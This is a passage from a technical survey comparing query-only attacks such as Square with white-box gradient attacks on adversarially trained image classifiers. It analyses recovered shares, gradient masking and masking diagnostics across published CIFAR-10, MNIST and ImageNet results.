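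An l∞ budget of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Tests by Moon and colleagues showed that a smaller budget opens a gap between query-only attacks and PGD even on an undefended network. Comparing an undefended model at 0.05 with a robust one at 4/255 would therefore attribute to adversarial training an effect that comes partly from the budget.

### Square on robust ImageNet models

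In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used 5,000 ImageNet images to attack an undefended ResNet-50 and nine robust models from RobustBench, all with an l∞ budget of 4/255. Three of the nine are ResNets with ordinary adversarial training. Four larger models, two ConvNeXt networks and two Swin transformers, also had extensive pretraining, data augmentation and weight averaging during training. The other two are a small vision transformer with a convolutional first stage and an ensemble that mixes a robust model with an undefended one.

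Square, the only score-based query-only attack in the study, was the most successful attack without white-box access. With 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 16.05% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 4.29% for a label-only attack and at most 3.56% for attacks that used undefended surrogate models. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84%.

The result for the undefended ResNet-50 is less certain. Djilani and colleagues write that Square's success fell from 79.04% to 16.06% with adversarial training, but elsewhere they give 79% as its success at a budget of 16/255 with twice as many queries. Their detailed tables for the larger budgets omit Square, so they don't show which settings produced the 79.04% figure.

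An independent result supports the first reading. Oe and colleagues tested Square with the same ε and query limit, and an undefended ResNet-50 misclassified 84.6% of images after the attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong without any attack. Square must therefore have caused errors on about 80% of the images the network had classified correctly, which is close to the disputed figure.

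If 79% is right, two effects explain the drop in Square's success rate to 16%, and each cut it by slightly more than half. First, fewer images are vulnerable. A white-box attack succeeds on nearly every image against the undefended network but on only 43.84% against the robust one. If Square had still succeeded on 79% of the vulnerable images, its overall success rate would have fallen to about 35%. Second, the remaining vulnerable images are harder to attack, which lowered the rate further, from 35% to 16%.

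### Three ways to measure the change

The next table covers the seven robust models for which Djilani and colleagues list Square's exact success rate. Their AutoAttack figures match the leaderboard's robust accuracies only if success rates are calculated over correctly classified images alone, so dividing Square's success rate by AutoAttack's gives the recovered share. Clean accuracy is roughly the leaderboard's robust accuracy divided by one minus AutoAttack's success rate. For Swin-L, that is 59.56% divided by 0.7402, or about 80%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the difference between the two attacks' success rates gives the gap in robust accuracy.

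| Model | AutoAttack success (%) | Square success (%) | Difference in success (points) | Gap in robust accuracy (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 30.0 | 15.3 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 27.8 | 18.5 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 19.1 | 14.8 | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 32% |
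| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 33% |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 33% |

From ResNet-18 to Swin-L, the difference in success rates shrinks from 30 to 17 points, which suggests that stronger defences bring the two attacks closer together. But the recovered share also falls, from 41% to 33%, which suggests the opposite. The gap in robust accuracy hardly changes, because clean accuracy rises from about 51% to 80% and offsets most of the drop in the success-rate difference.

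Comparing the undefended ResNet-50 with the adversarially trained one makes the disagreement between the measures clearer. For the undefended model, assuming that a white-box attack succeeds on every image and Square succeeds on 79%, the difference in success rates is 21 points, the gap in robust accuracy is about 16 points and the recovered share is 79%. For the adversarially trained model, the figures are 28 points, 17 points and 37%. Judged by robust accuracy alone, adversarial training appears to have almost no effect on the attacker's disadvantage, but the share of the damage that queries recover falls by more than half.

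Djilani and colleagues conclude that defences built to withstand AutoAttack also help against weaker attackers. The table supports this for large improvements but not for small ones. Square's success rate falls by more than half from the weakest model to the strongest. AutoAttack succeeds less often on the larger ConvNeXt and Swin models than on the smaller ones, but Square's success rate stays between 8.56% and 8.90% on all four, a range smaller than the sampling error.

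### Few queries or many

With no queries, the gap equals the accuracy that the white-box attack removes, which is more than 90 points on a typical undefended CIFAR-10 network and between 30 and 47 points on the 16 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under l∞. As the attacker makes more queries, the undefended network's accuracy drops towards zero and its gap closes. The robust network's accuracy drops more slowly, so at some number of queries its gap becomes wider than the undefended network's.

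Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give an example from the early part of this process in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and attacked both versions at 8/255. PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 93.07% to 2.25%, and Square reduced it to 42.67%. PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 82.60% to 51.59%, and Square reduced it to 81.32%.

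The next table compares this test with two others that allowed more queries. The undefended ImageNet figures use the assumptions above. The undefended figures in the last row are based on Krone and colleagues' test, in which Square fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on every image.

| Test | Queries per image | Gap, undefended | Gap, robust | Share, undefended | Share, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
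| CIFAR-10, Eykholt and colleagues | Probably under 500 | 40 points | 30 points | 55% | 4% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Djilani and colleagues | 1,000 | About 16 points | 17 points | 79% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's 16 networks | 5,000 | Near 0 | 8.8 points | Near 100% | 77% |

Adversarial training narrows the gap in the first row, leaves it almost unchanged in the second, and widens it in the third. The recovered share falls in all three. The tests differ in their images and networks as well as their query limits.

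The estimate of under 500 queries in the first row comes from *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026), which gave Square exactly 500 queries per image at the same budget. The extended version (2025) contains four sets of results for ordinary ResNet-18s with identical default settings, and Square left them with 26% to 34% accuracy. An attack that leaves 42.67% accuracy has probably used fewer queries.

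The same study helps to locate the crossover on CIFAR-10. After 500 queries, Square leaves the ordinary networks with about 30% accuracy. A white-box attack would leave them with almost none, so the gap is about 30 points. An adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 86% kept 68% under Square. Croce and Hein's white-box attack left four networks of similar clean accuracy with between 42% and 56%, which suggests a gap of 12 to 26 points for this one. The gap is therefore probably still wider on the undefended networks after 500 queries, but by 5,000 queries it is wider on the adversarially trained network.

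Counting the queries to a first success seems to give yet another answer, that adversarial training narrows the gap. In 100 trials by Eykholt and colleagues, it raised PGD's average from 7 to 21 queries and Square's from 63 to 72. Square needed 9.5 times as many queries as PGD on the undefended network but only 3.4 times as many on the robust one. However, every trial succeeded, even on the robust network, where PGD had failed on more than half of the images, so the perturbations probably grew beyond the stated budget. The ratios are therefore weak evidence about attacks with a fixed ε.

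### What more queries achieve on robust models

The query limit in *RobustBlack* was low for images with 150,528 colour values. Square had a fifth of the queries it gets in AutoAttack. Its squares started at 80% of the image's area and were still about 13 pixels wide when the queries ran out, so the attack never reached finer changes.

Djilani and colleagues also doubled the query budget at 16/255 for Square and other attacks. They report results before and after the change only for BASES and TREMBA, which combine queries with surrogate models, so their results don't show how much Square gained. On the robust ResNet-50, doubling the queries raised BASES's success rate from 13.76% to 14.05% and TREMBA's from 32.67% to 37.79%. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for BASES but not for TREMBA.

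On the robust ImageNet network that Croce and Hein attacked at the same ε, Square recovered 46% of the white-box damage with 5,000 queries, compared with 37% with 1,000 queries on the ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*. If the two networks are about equally hard to search, this roughly indicates that five times as many queries add nine percentage points and still leave more than half of the damage unrecovered.

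Plots of attack success against query count can be misleading on robust models. In *STBA* (2024), a study of low-query attacks, existing query-based attacks barely reached 40% success on robust CIFAR-10 models with 5,000 queries. In other tests they levelled off at about 60%, and a larger budget did not help. A flat curve could mean either that the search is stuck or that few vulnerable images remain. Even the strongest white-box attack succeeded on only 34% to 58% of correctly classified images across Croce and Hein's 16 CIFAR-10 networks. Adding the white-box result to the same plot would separate the two explanations.

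In the tests by Dong and colleagues, SPSA was still slowly gaining on PGD at a limit of roughly 400,000 queries. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, need higher limits on any model. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks without white-box access, allows 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would not produce any adversarial examples at the lower limit.

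### Why the recovered share falls

A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a white-box attack can lower the correct class's margin by at most $R$ within the perturbation budget, and a query-only attack can lower it by a fixed fraction $\rho$ of that. The white-box attack then succeeds on images whose margin is below $R$, and the query-only attack on those whose margin is below $\rho R$. More queries raise $\rho$.

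On an undefended network, most margins are small compared with $R$, so even an inefficient attack can cross them. Adversarial training widens the margins, reduces $R$, or both, so fooling the model on many images takes an attack almost as strong as the white-box one. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that margins are spread evenly from zero to some maximum.

| Network | Largest margin | White-box success | Few queries (ρ = 0.1): gap | Few queries: share | Many queries (ρ = 0.7): gap | Many queries: share |
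|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2R | 100% | 50 points | 50% | 0 points | 100% |
| Robust | 2R | 50% | 45 points | 10% | 15 points | 70% |
| More robust | 4R | 25% | 22.5 points | 10% | 7.5 points | 70% |

The gaps here are differences in success rate. The robust network has a smaller gap than the undefended one when queries are few and a larger gap when they are many, but the share is lower in both cases. The more robust network has half the gap of the robust one and the same share.

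Real models behave similarly. The share is nearly constant across Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks, although their robustness varies widely. In *RobustBlack* it stays within a few percentage points of one third on every model except ResNet-18. The share therefore seems to change mostly when a model first becomes robust, and further robustness mainly reduces the number of vulnerable images.

The model does not determine whether adversarial training changes $\rho$. The training might make the loss surface easier or harder to search, apart from its effect on the margins.

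### Smoother loss surfaces and smaller gradients

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, so the network behaves almost linearly near each image. Penalising curvature directly gave them robustness comparable to adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that normalised curvature (curvature relative to the size of the gradient) falls by more than three orders of magnitude.

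A smooth loss should help an attacker who estimates gradients, because the gradient changes little from one step to the next. If the curvature is at most $\sigma$, a move of length $s$ changes the gradient $g$ by at most $\sigma s$, or a fraction $\sigma s/\|g\|$ of its length. When normalized curvature falls a thousandfold, so does this fraction, and the attacker can combine estimates from many steps because they all approximate nearly the same gradient. Smoothness does not make each estimate more precise, since for small probes the cosine between a random-direction estimate and the true gradient depends only on the number of directions and the number of colour values.

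Smaller gradients alone should do little to widen the gap when the attacker sees exact scores. Halving every entry of the gradient halves the differences between queries but leaves their signs and relative sizes unchanged, so the attacker loses no information about the gradient's direction. The main effect of smaller gradients is that a step of a given length reduces the margin by less, which hinders white-box attacks just as much. If a service rounded probabilities to two decimal places, however, many small probes would return the same answer as the original image.

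The experiments do not show much benefit from smoothness. NES and SPSA both fell well short of PGD on adversarially trained networks, and SPSA did worse than would be expected with a steady gradient. Measuring the cosine between successive gradients during an attack on a robust network would show whether the gradient turns more than the curvature figures suggest. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found a cosine of about 0.9, but they measured it on an undefended network.

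For random search, the convergence result of Andriushchenko and colleagues also favours smooth models. With the best choice of step size, the number of queries that guarantees a point where the gradient is no longer than $\tau$ is

$$T = \frac{8\,C L\,\Delta}{\tilde C^2 \tau^2}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $\Delta$ is the total expected fall in the function the attack minimizes, and $C$ and $\tilde C$ describe the random updates. Reducing $L$ a thousandfold reduces the required queries a thousandfold. But adversarial training also makes the gradient at the original image smaller. If the gradient's norm is already below $\tau$ there, the guarantee holds before the attack has made any progress. So the formula cannot show that robust models are easier to fool.

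A more direct test compares robust models that reached low curvature in different ways. Square recovered about as much on Croce and Hein's three curvature-penalised networks as on the others. Among robust networks, training explicitly for smoothness therefore makes little difference to the share Square recovers. However, PGD training also produces smooth networks, so the test covers a narrow range of curvature.

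Larger margins relative to the attacker's reach are enough to explain Square's poor results on the most robust models. Djilani and colleagues instead attribute these results to a difference in shape between the models' decision boundaries and the surrogate's, but this cannot be the reason because Square does not use a surrogate.

### Training settings and smoothness

Zimmer and Karame argue that smoothness makes a model harder to attack with queries. They trained models without adversarial examples, varying the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights), momentum and batch size, and ran Square on 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255. In the extended *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, a lower learning rate increased the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, measured on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

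Their argument starts from an inequality that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group derived for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that causes an error:

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, and $g$ and $\sigma$ are the gradient and the largest curvature at the original image. If $c$ is 1 and the gradient has length 10, the bound is 0.1 with no curvature and 0.06 with a curvature of 20. More curvature can therefore allow a smaller perturbation to succeed. Because the inequality applies to every attack, including white-box ones, it helps explain why smooth models are more robust in general, but it doesn't show how much of a white-box attack's success a query-only attack can recover.

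The results for single networks fit the claim at first sight:

| Learning rate | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, after Square | Accuracy removed (points) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, after Square | Accuracy removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 70 | – | – | – |
| 0.001 | 89% | 20% | 69 | 47% | 12% | 35 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 22% | 71 | 65% | 30% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 26% | 69 | 69% | 34% | 35 |
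| 0.4 | 93% | 26% | 67 | 67% | 31% | 36 |

Accuracy after the attack rises with the learning rate, as Zimmer and Karame predicted, but clean accuracy rises by about the same amount. Square removed 66 to 72 points of accuracy across all 15 learning rates on CIFAR-10, and 33 to 37 points across all nine on ImageNet. The simplest explanation is that better-trained networks classify more images correctly and with larger margins, whether or not smoothness contributes.

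Other settings support this explanation. High weight decay should make a network smoother, yet at the highest value clean accuracy fell to 79% and accuracy after the Square attack fell to 16%. With very high momentum, the figures were 84% and 17%. Both networks did about as badly under attack as the one with the lowest learning rate, which had 83% clean accuracy and should have been the least smooth of the three. The four sets of results at the default settings differ by up to eight points, so small differences between settings mean little.

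Zimmer and Karame found stronger effects in ensembles whose members had trained on separate parts of the data. With three members and evenly mixed data, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under the Square attack from 20% to 48% and clean accuracy from 75% to 92%. Square removed 55 points of accuracy at the lower rate and 44 at the higher one, so the rise in clean accuracy explains only part of the improvement. Smoothness might explain the rest, but combining several networks also changes the margins.

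Changing these settings has a much smaller effect than adversarial training. A search over 100 combinations found settings that left a single network with 30% accuracy under Square, compared with an average of 28% across the earlier runs. The adversarially trained network kept 68%. Its clean accuracy was 86%, close to the 87% of the ordinary network with a learning rate of 0.0008, which kept only 21% under Square. Higher clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the effect of adversarial training, although it could explain most of the effect of the learning rate.

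## When does a query-only attack beat PGD?

A query-only attack can beat PGD only when PGD misses adversarial examples within the perturbation budget because following the gradient does not lead to them. On a few adversarially trained models, Square does better than every standard gradient-based attack. More often, it does better than PGD run with one loss function but worse than PGD run with another.

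### Forms of gradient masking

The simplest form of gradient masking is a saturated loss. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. Croce and Hein give the gradient of the cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities sum to one, so this equals

$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

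Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct one, weighted by its probability. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the wrong classes have weights of 0.047 and 0.002. Multiplying the logits by 10 cuts the larger weight to about $10^{-13}$, and multiplying them by 100 cuts it to about $10^{-130}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so when the logits are multiplied by 100, the computer stores both weights as zero.

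A tiny gradient does no harm under l∞, because PGD uses only the signs of its entries, but a gradient of exactly zero has no signs to follow. Square compares logits instead, and the difference between 1,000 and 700 is easy to measure. (If the attacker could see only the rounded probabilities, Square would be stuck too.)

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon's group. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss barely worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant changed none of the network's decisions but made PGD much more effective.

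Saturation still leads evaluators to overestimate robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on a ballot-reading ResNet-20 with a perturbation budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. Accuracy should fall to zero, but one iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss left it at 16%.

Other models have shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not smooth. Rounding the colour values, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a workaround that runs the model as usual but replaces the non-smooth step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can leave the image unchanged.

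In spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent, an attack's success depends heavily on how it approximates the gradient. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step attack on a single network succeeded on 27% to 80% of images, depending on the approximation. The approximation used in training, which is also the usual choice for the attack, gave 52%. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tries several approximations on each image and runs Square as a separate check.

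Models that add noise or randomly transform the input have random gradients. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, but PGD can correct for this by averaging over many draws. The randomness also makes query results noisy, so these models seldom give query-only attacks an advantage.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. White-box attacks repaired to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

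### MNIST

Square beats the standard white-box attacks on Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network. With an l∞ budget of 0.3, APGD lowers the network's accuracy from 98.53% to 90.57%, with either the cross-entropy or the targeted DLR loss. Square lowers it to 88.56%, which is 2.0 points further and makes its total drop 125% of APGD's. Croce and Hein also tested eight other MNIST models. Square beat every white-box attack on seven of them, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and on the eighth both Square and APGD reduced accuracy to zero.

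One of these models has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, which is at most 0.65 points above the true robust accuracy. The best white-box attack reduced it only to 94.88%, which Square's result shows is at least 0.9 points too high.

More computation removes most of the difference on the Mądry network. APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, with five restarts, lowers accuracy to 89.75%, and the best white-box result that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite is 88.13%. They ran Square 50 times with 20,000 queries each, up to a million per image, and lowered accuracy to 88.25%. Gradient attacks can therefore find adversarial examples on this network, but with difficulty. On another MNIST network, trained with the TRADES method, the same 50-run procedure lowered accuracy to 92.58%, below the best earlier white-box result of 93.33%.

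Part of the explanation may be that MNIST images are nearly black and white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, since a black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to black. A network that has learned to do something like this would hardly react to small changes in most pixels, so its gradient with respect to those pixels would be close to zero.

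Query-only attacks beat PGD by much more when the attacker uses a norm the network was not trained for. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's l∞-trained MNIST network under l2, giving each query-only attack 10,000 queries. The table gives the robust accuracy.

| l2 budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 restarts | Bandit | SignHunter | Square, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
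| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

The large gain from restarts suggests that PGD is getting stuck. But a query-only attack also needs a suitable search to beat it. SignHunter spreads the l2 budget evenly, so with a budget of 2.5 over 784 pixels it can change each pixel by only 0.09, well within the l∞ budget of 0.3 that the network was trained to withstand. Square can concentrate the budget on a few pixels and exceed 0.3 there.

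### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Clean logit pairing does this with pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both take much less computation than adversarial training because they need no attack during training, and they seemed to make networks robust to PGD.

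In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own logit pairing models and showed that most of the apparent robustness was not real. They ran PGD with its default settings, then with larger steps and more iterations, and finally with many restarts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square once on the same networks, with 20,000 queries. The l∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 (twice the usual value) on CIFAR-10.

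| Network | PGD, default | PGD, tuned | PGD, tuned, many restarts | SPSA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, the strongest PGD attack could take up to two million gradient steps per image. Square did slightly worse than this attack on one network and better on the other, using a hundredth as many queries. On CIFAR-10, tuned PGD with restarts beat Square on both networks.

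PGD can get stuck on these networks even though their gradients are neither zero nor random. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where PGD stops although the loss is higher elsewhere. On some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Step size matters because a large step can jump over a local maximum. The default PGD attack on MNIST moves each pixel by 0.01 per step and the tuned one by about 0.2, while Square can move a pixel by 0.6. SPSA estimates the local slope from small probes, so it gets stuck at many of the same maxima as PGD.

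### The Xiao network

The CIFAR-10 network from Xiao's group uses layers that keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, making the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away.

Croce and Hein tested the model with an l∞ budget of 0.031. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%. APGD lowered this to 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss, and to 31.27% with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts. Square lowered it to 20.44%. FAB, the white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, found no adversarial examples.

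Square could also lower the network's robust accuracy further. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. The paper that introduced the network had reported 52.4%.

### When a better loss reverses the result

On several other CIFAR-10 networks, Square beats APGD on the cross-entropy but loses to APGD on the targeted DLR loss. These are all the cases among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, with an l∞ budget of 0.031 for the Atzmon network and 8/255 for the rest:

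| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Square | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 41.16% |
| Pang, adversarially trained | 80.89% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% |
| Pang, not adversarially trained | 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% |

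Square's recovered share on the Atzmon network is about 2,000% when measured against the cross-entropy attack, because the cross-entropy attack removes only 1.6 points of accuracy. The share is 83% when measured against the targeted DLR attack. The same change of loss lowers the share on Pang's adversarially trained network from 131% to 83%. Both 83% figures are close to the 77% average on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, so the shares above 100% reflect a poor choice of loss rather than a special advantage of queries.

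Square's advantage over the cross-entropy attack is also weak evidence of how robust the networks really are. On the Zhang and Xu network, Square lowers accuracy 4.5 points further than that attack does, but APGD with the better loss lowers it almost 30 points further than Square. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which compared SPSA with gradient-based attacks, also found signs of masking in the training methods used for this network and the Zhang and Wang network.

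### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can itself cause masking if the attack used in training is too weak. PGD is slow to run on every batch, so some trainers use a single gradient step instead. Tramèr and colleagues show that the network can then reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient step points the wrong way. In the second case, training produces harmlessly perturbed images that the network classifies easily.

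They found the second outcome in an Inception-v3 network that an earlier group had trained on single-step perturbations of ImageNet images. The single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not flat.

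With a budget of 16/256, the single-step attack raised the trained network's error rate from 22.0% to only 26.6%. Taking a random step before the gradient step raised it to 64.8%. Taking two gradient steps instead raised it to 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful than the gradient near the image.

PGD usually starts from a random point and takes many steps, so this kind of masking should hinder it much less. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on perturbations that combined a random step with one gradient step. The network kept more than 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. They did not run query-only attacks on their networks, so the experiments show that a query-only attack might beat a single-step attack, but they don't show that it would beat PGD.

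Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, so the network in training cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradients. The single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss on two Inception-v3 networks trained this way. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step. Even without the masking, the networks remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks.

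*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) adds penalties that discourage masking during single-step training. Not every single-step method leads to masking, though. The CIFAR-10 network from Wong's group was also trained on single-step attacks, but Square's recovered share on it is 75%, which is typical of PGD-trained networks.

### The diagnostic rule

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs of masking:

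- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.
- Attacks without gradients beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues make checking for the second sign routine, using at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack. They also compare attacks image by image. In that comparison on the Mądry networks, of the 10,000 MNIST test images, each APGD attack missed at least 207 that some other attack in AutoAttack broke. On CIFAR-10, APGD with the targeted DLR loss missed only 24 such images.

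When a query-only attack clearly wins, the white-box evaluation has overstated robustness, but gradient masking is not necessarily the reason. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked five CIFAR-10 networks that used adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing or both. On all five, SPSA beat default PGD, and tuned PGD with a single start beat SPSA. On the network trained only on adversarial examples, accuracy was 16.0% under default PGD, 11.8% under SPSA and 7.6% under tuned PGD. The default attack took ten steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 16, so it could barely get from the centre of the allowed range to its edge. Adding a few steps would have been more sensible than concluding that the network's gradients were useless.

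The rule is less reliable when the white-box attack leaves lower accuracy, because the query-only attack may just be weak. Croce and Hein's results include two clear examples. On a network by Kim and Wang, accuracy is 56.64% under APGD on the cross-entropy, 61.30% under Square, and 35.93% under APGD on the targeted DLR loss. On another network, by Wang and Zhang, the corresponding figures are 59.09%, 64.22% and 33.61%. In both cases the cross-entropy evaluation passes the check because Square leaves higher accuracy, yet it overstates robustness by more than 20 points.

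Researchers still treat passing this test as if it ruled out gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA on several kinds of classifier. SPSA is weaker on most of them, so the paper concludes that those classifiers do not mask their gradients, and it flags one type of Laplace-kernel classifier as an exception. But most of these tests used only 16 samples per gradient estimate. On 28×28 images, 16 random directions give a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, so SPSA would probably lose to PGD even if the gradients were partly masked. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) makes a similar argument for a single-step defence but uses Square, which is a harder test to pass.

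A defence can also interfere with the queries. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a form of gradient masking can neutralise score-based attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models defeat most gradient-free attacks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that even all five warning signs together are not a conclusive test, a caution that also came with the original list. Passing the check is useful evidence only if the query-only attack is strong and the evaluator has also tried several white-box losses, step sizes and restarts.

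### Attacks that change only a few pixels

Under an l0 budget, the attacker may change only a fixed number of pixels, but can give them any colour. This budget is a useful further test because PGD can struggle under it even when the model's gradients are informative. The attacker must choose which pixels to change, and there are about $10^{48}$ ways to choose 24 pixels from a 32×32 image. A small gradient step cannot move from one choice to another.

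*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) searches these choices at random. It starts with a random set of pixels and sets each of their colour channels to its lowest or highest value. It then repeatedly swaps some of these pixels for others with new random colours and keeps the swap if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the run goes on. The table gives accuracy after this attack and after PGD₀, a version of PGD for l0 budgets.

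| Network | Pixels changed | PGD₀, exact gradients | PGD₀, estimated gradients | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet VGG-16, undefended | 50 | 13.0% | 38.6% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, undefended | 50 | 18.8% | 48.2% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, l2-trained | 24 | 31.3% | – | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, l1-trained | 24 | 27.3% | – | 19.0% |

Sparse-RS used at most 10,000 queries and beat PGD₀ on all four ImageNet networks. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain this, because PGD₀ was far more effective on these networks with exact gradients than with estimated ones. Croce and colleagues attribute Sparse-RS's advantage to the discrete set of allowed perturbations. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had reported the same pattern for an earlier query-only attack, CornerSearch, which needed a median of 2 changed pixels to fool a CIFAR-10 network, while three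 white-box attacks needed 11 to 47.

Gradient methods for this problem have since improved. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) chooses pixels and their colours separately. Its white-box attack gives every pixel a continuous score, updates the scores with gradients, and changes only the pixels with the highest scores. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new random scores to escape the local maximum. Zhong and Liu report that it outperforms the other white-box attacks for sparse perturbations, so Sparse-RS may have led partly because the white-box attacks it was compared with were weak. They still combine their attack with a query-only one when they evaluate a model.

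## When do query-only attacks make a weak model look strong?

A query-only attack overstates robustness when its search stalls before finding adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. Sometimes the search stalls for no obvious reason, and sometimes it stalls because a defender has altered the model's outputs to block it, leaving the underlying network as weak as before. Gradient masking misleads white-box attacks rather than query-only ones.

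### Networks that Square fails to break

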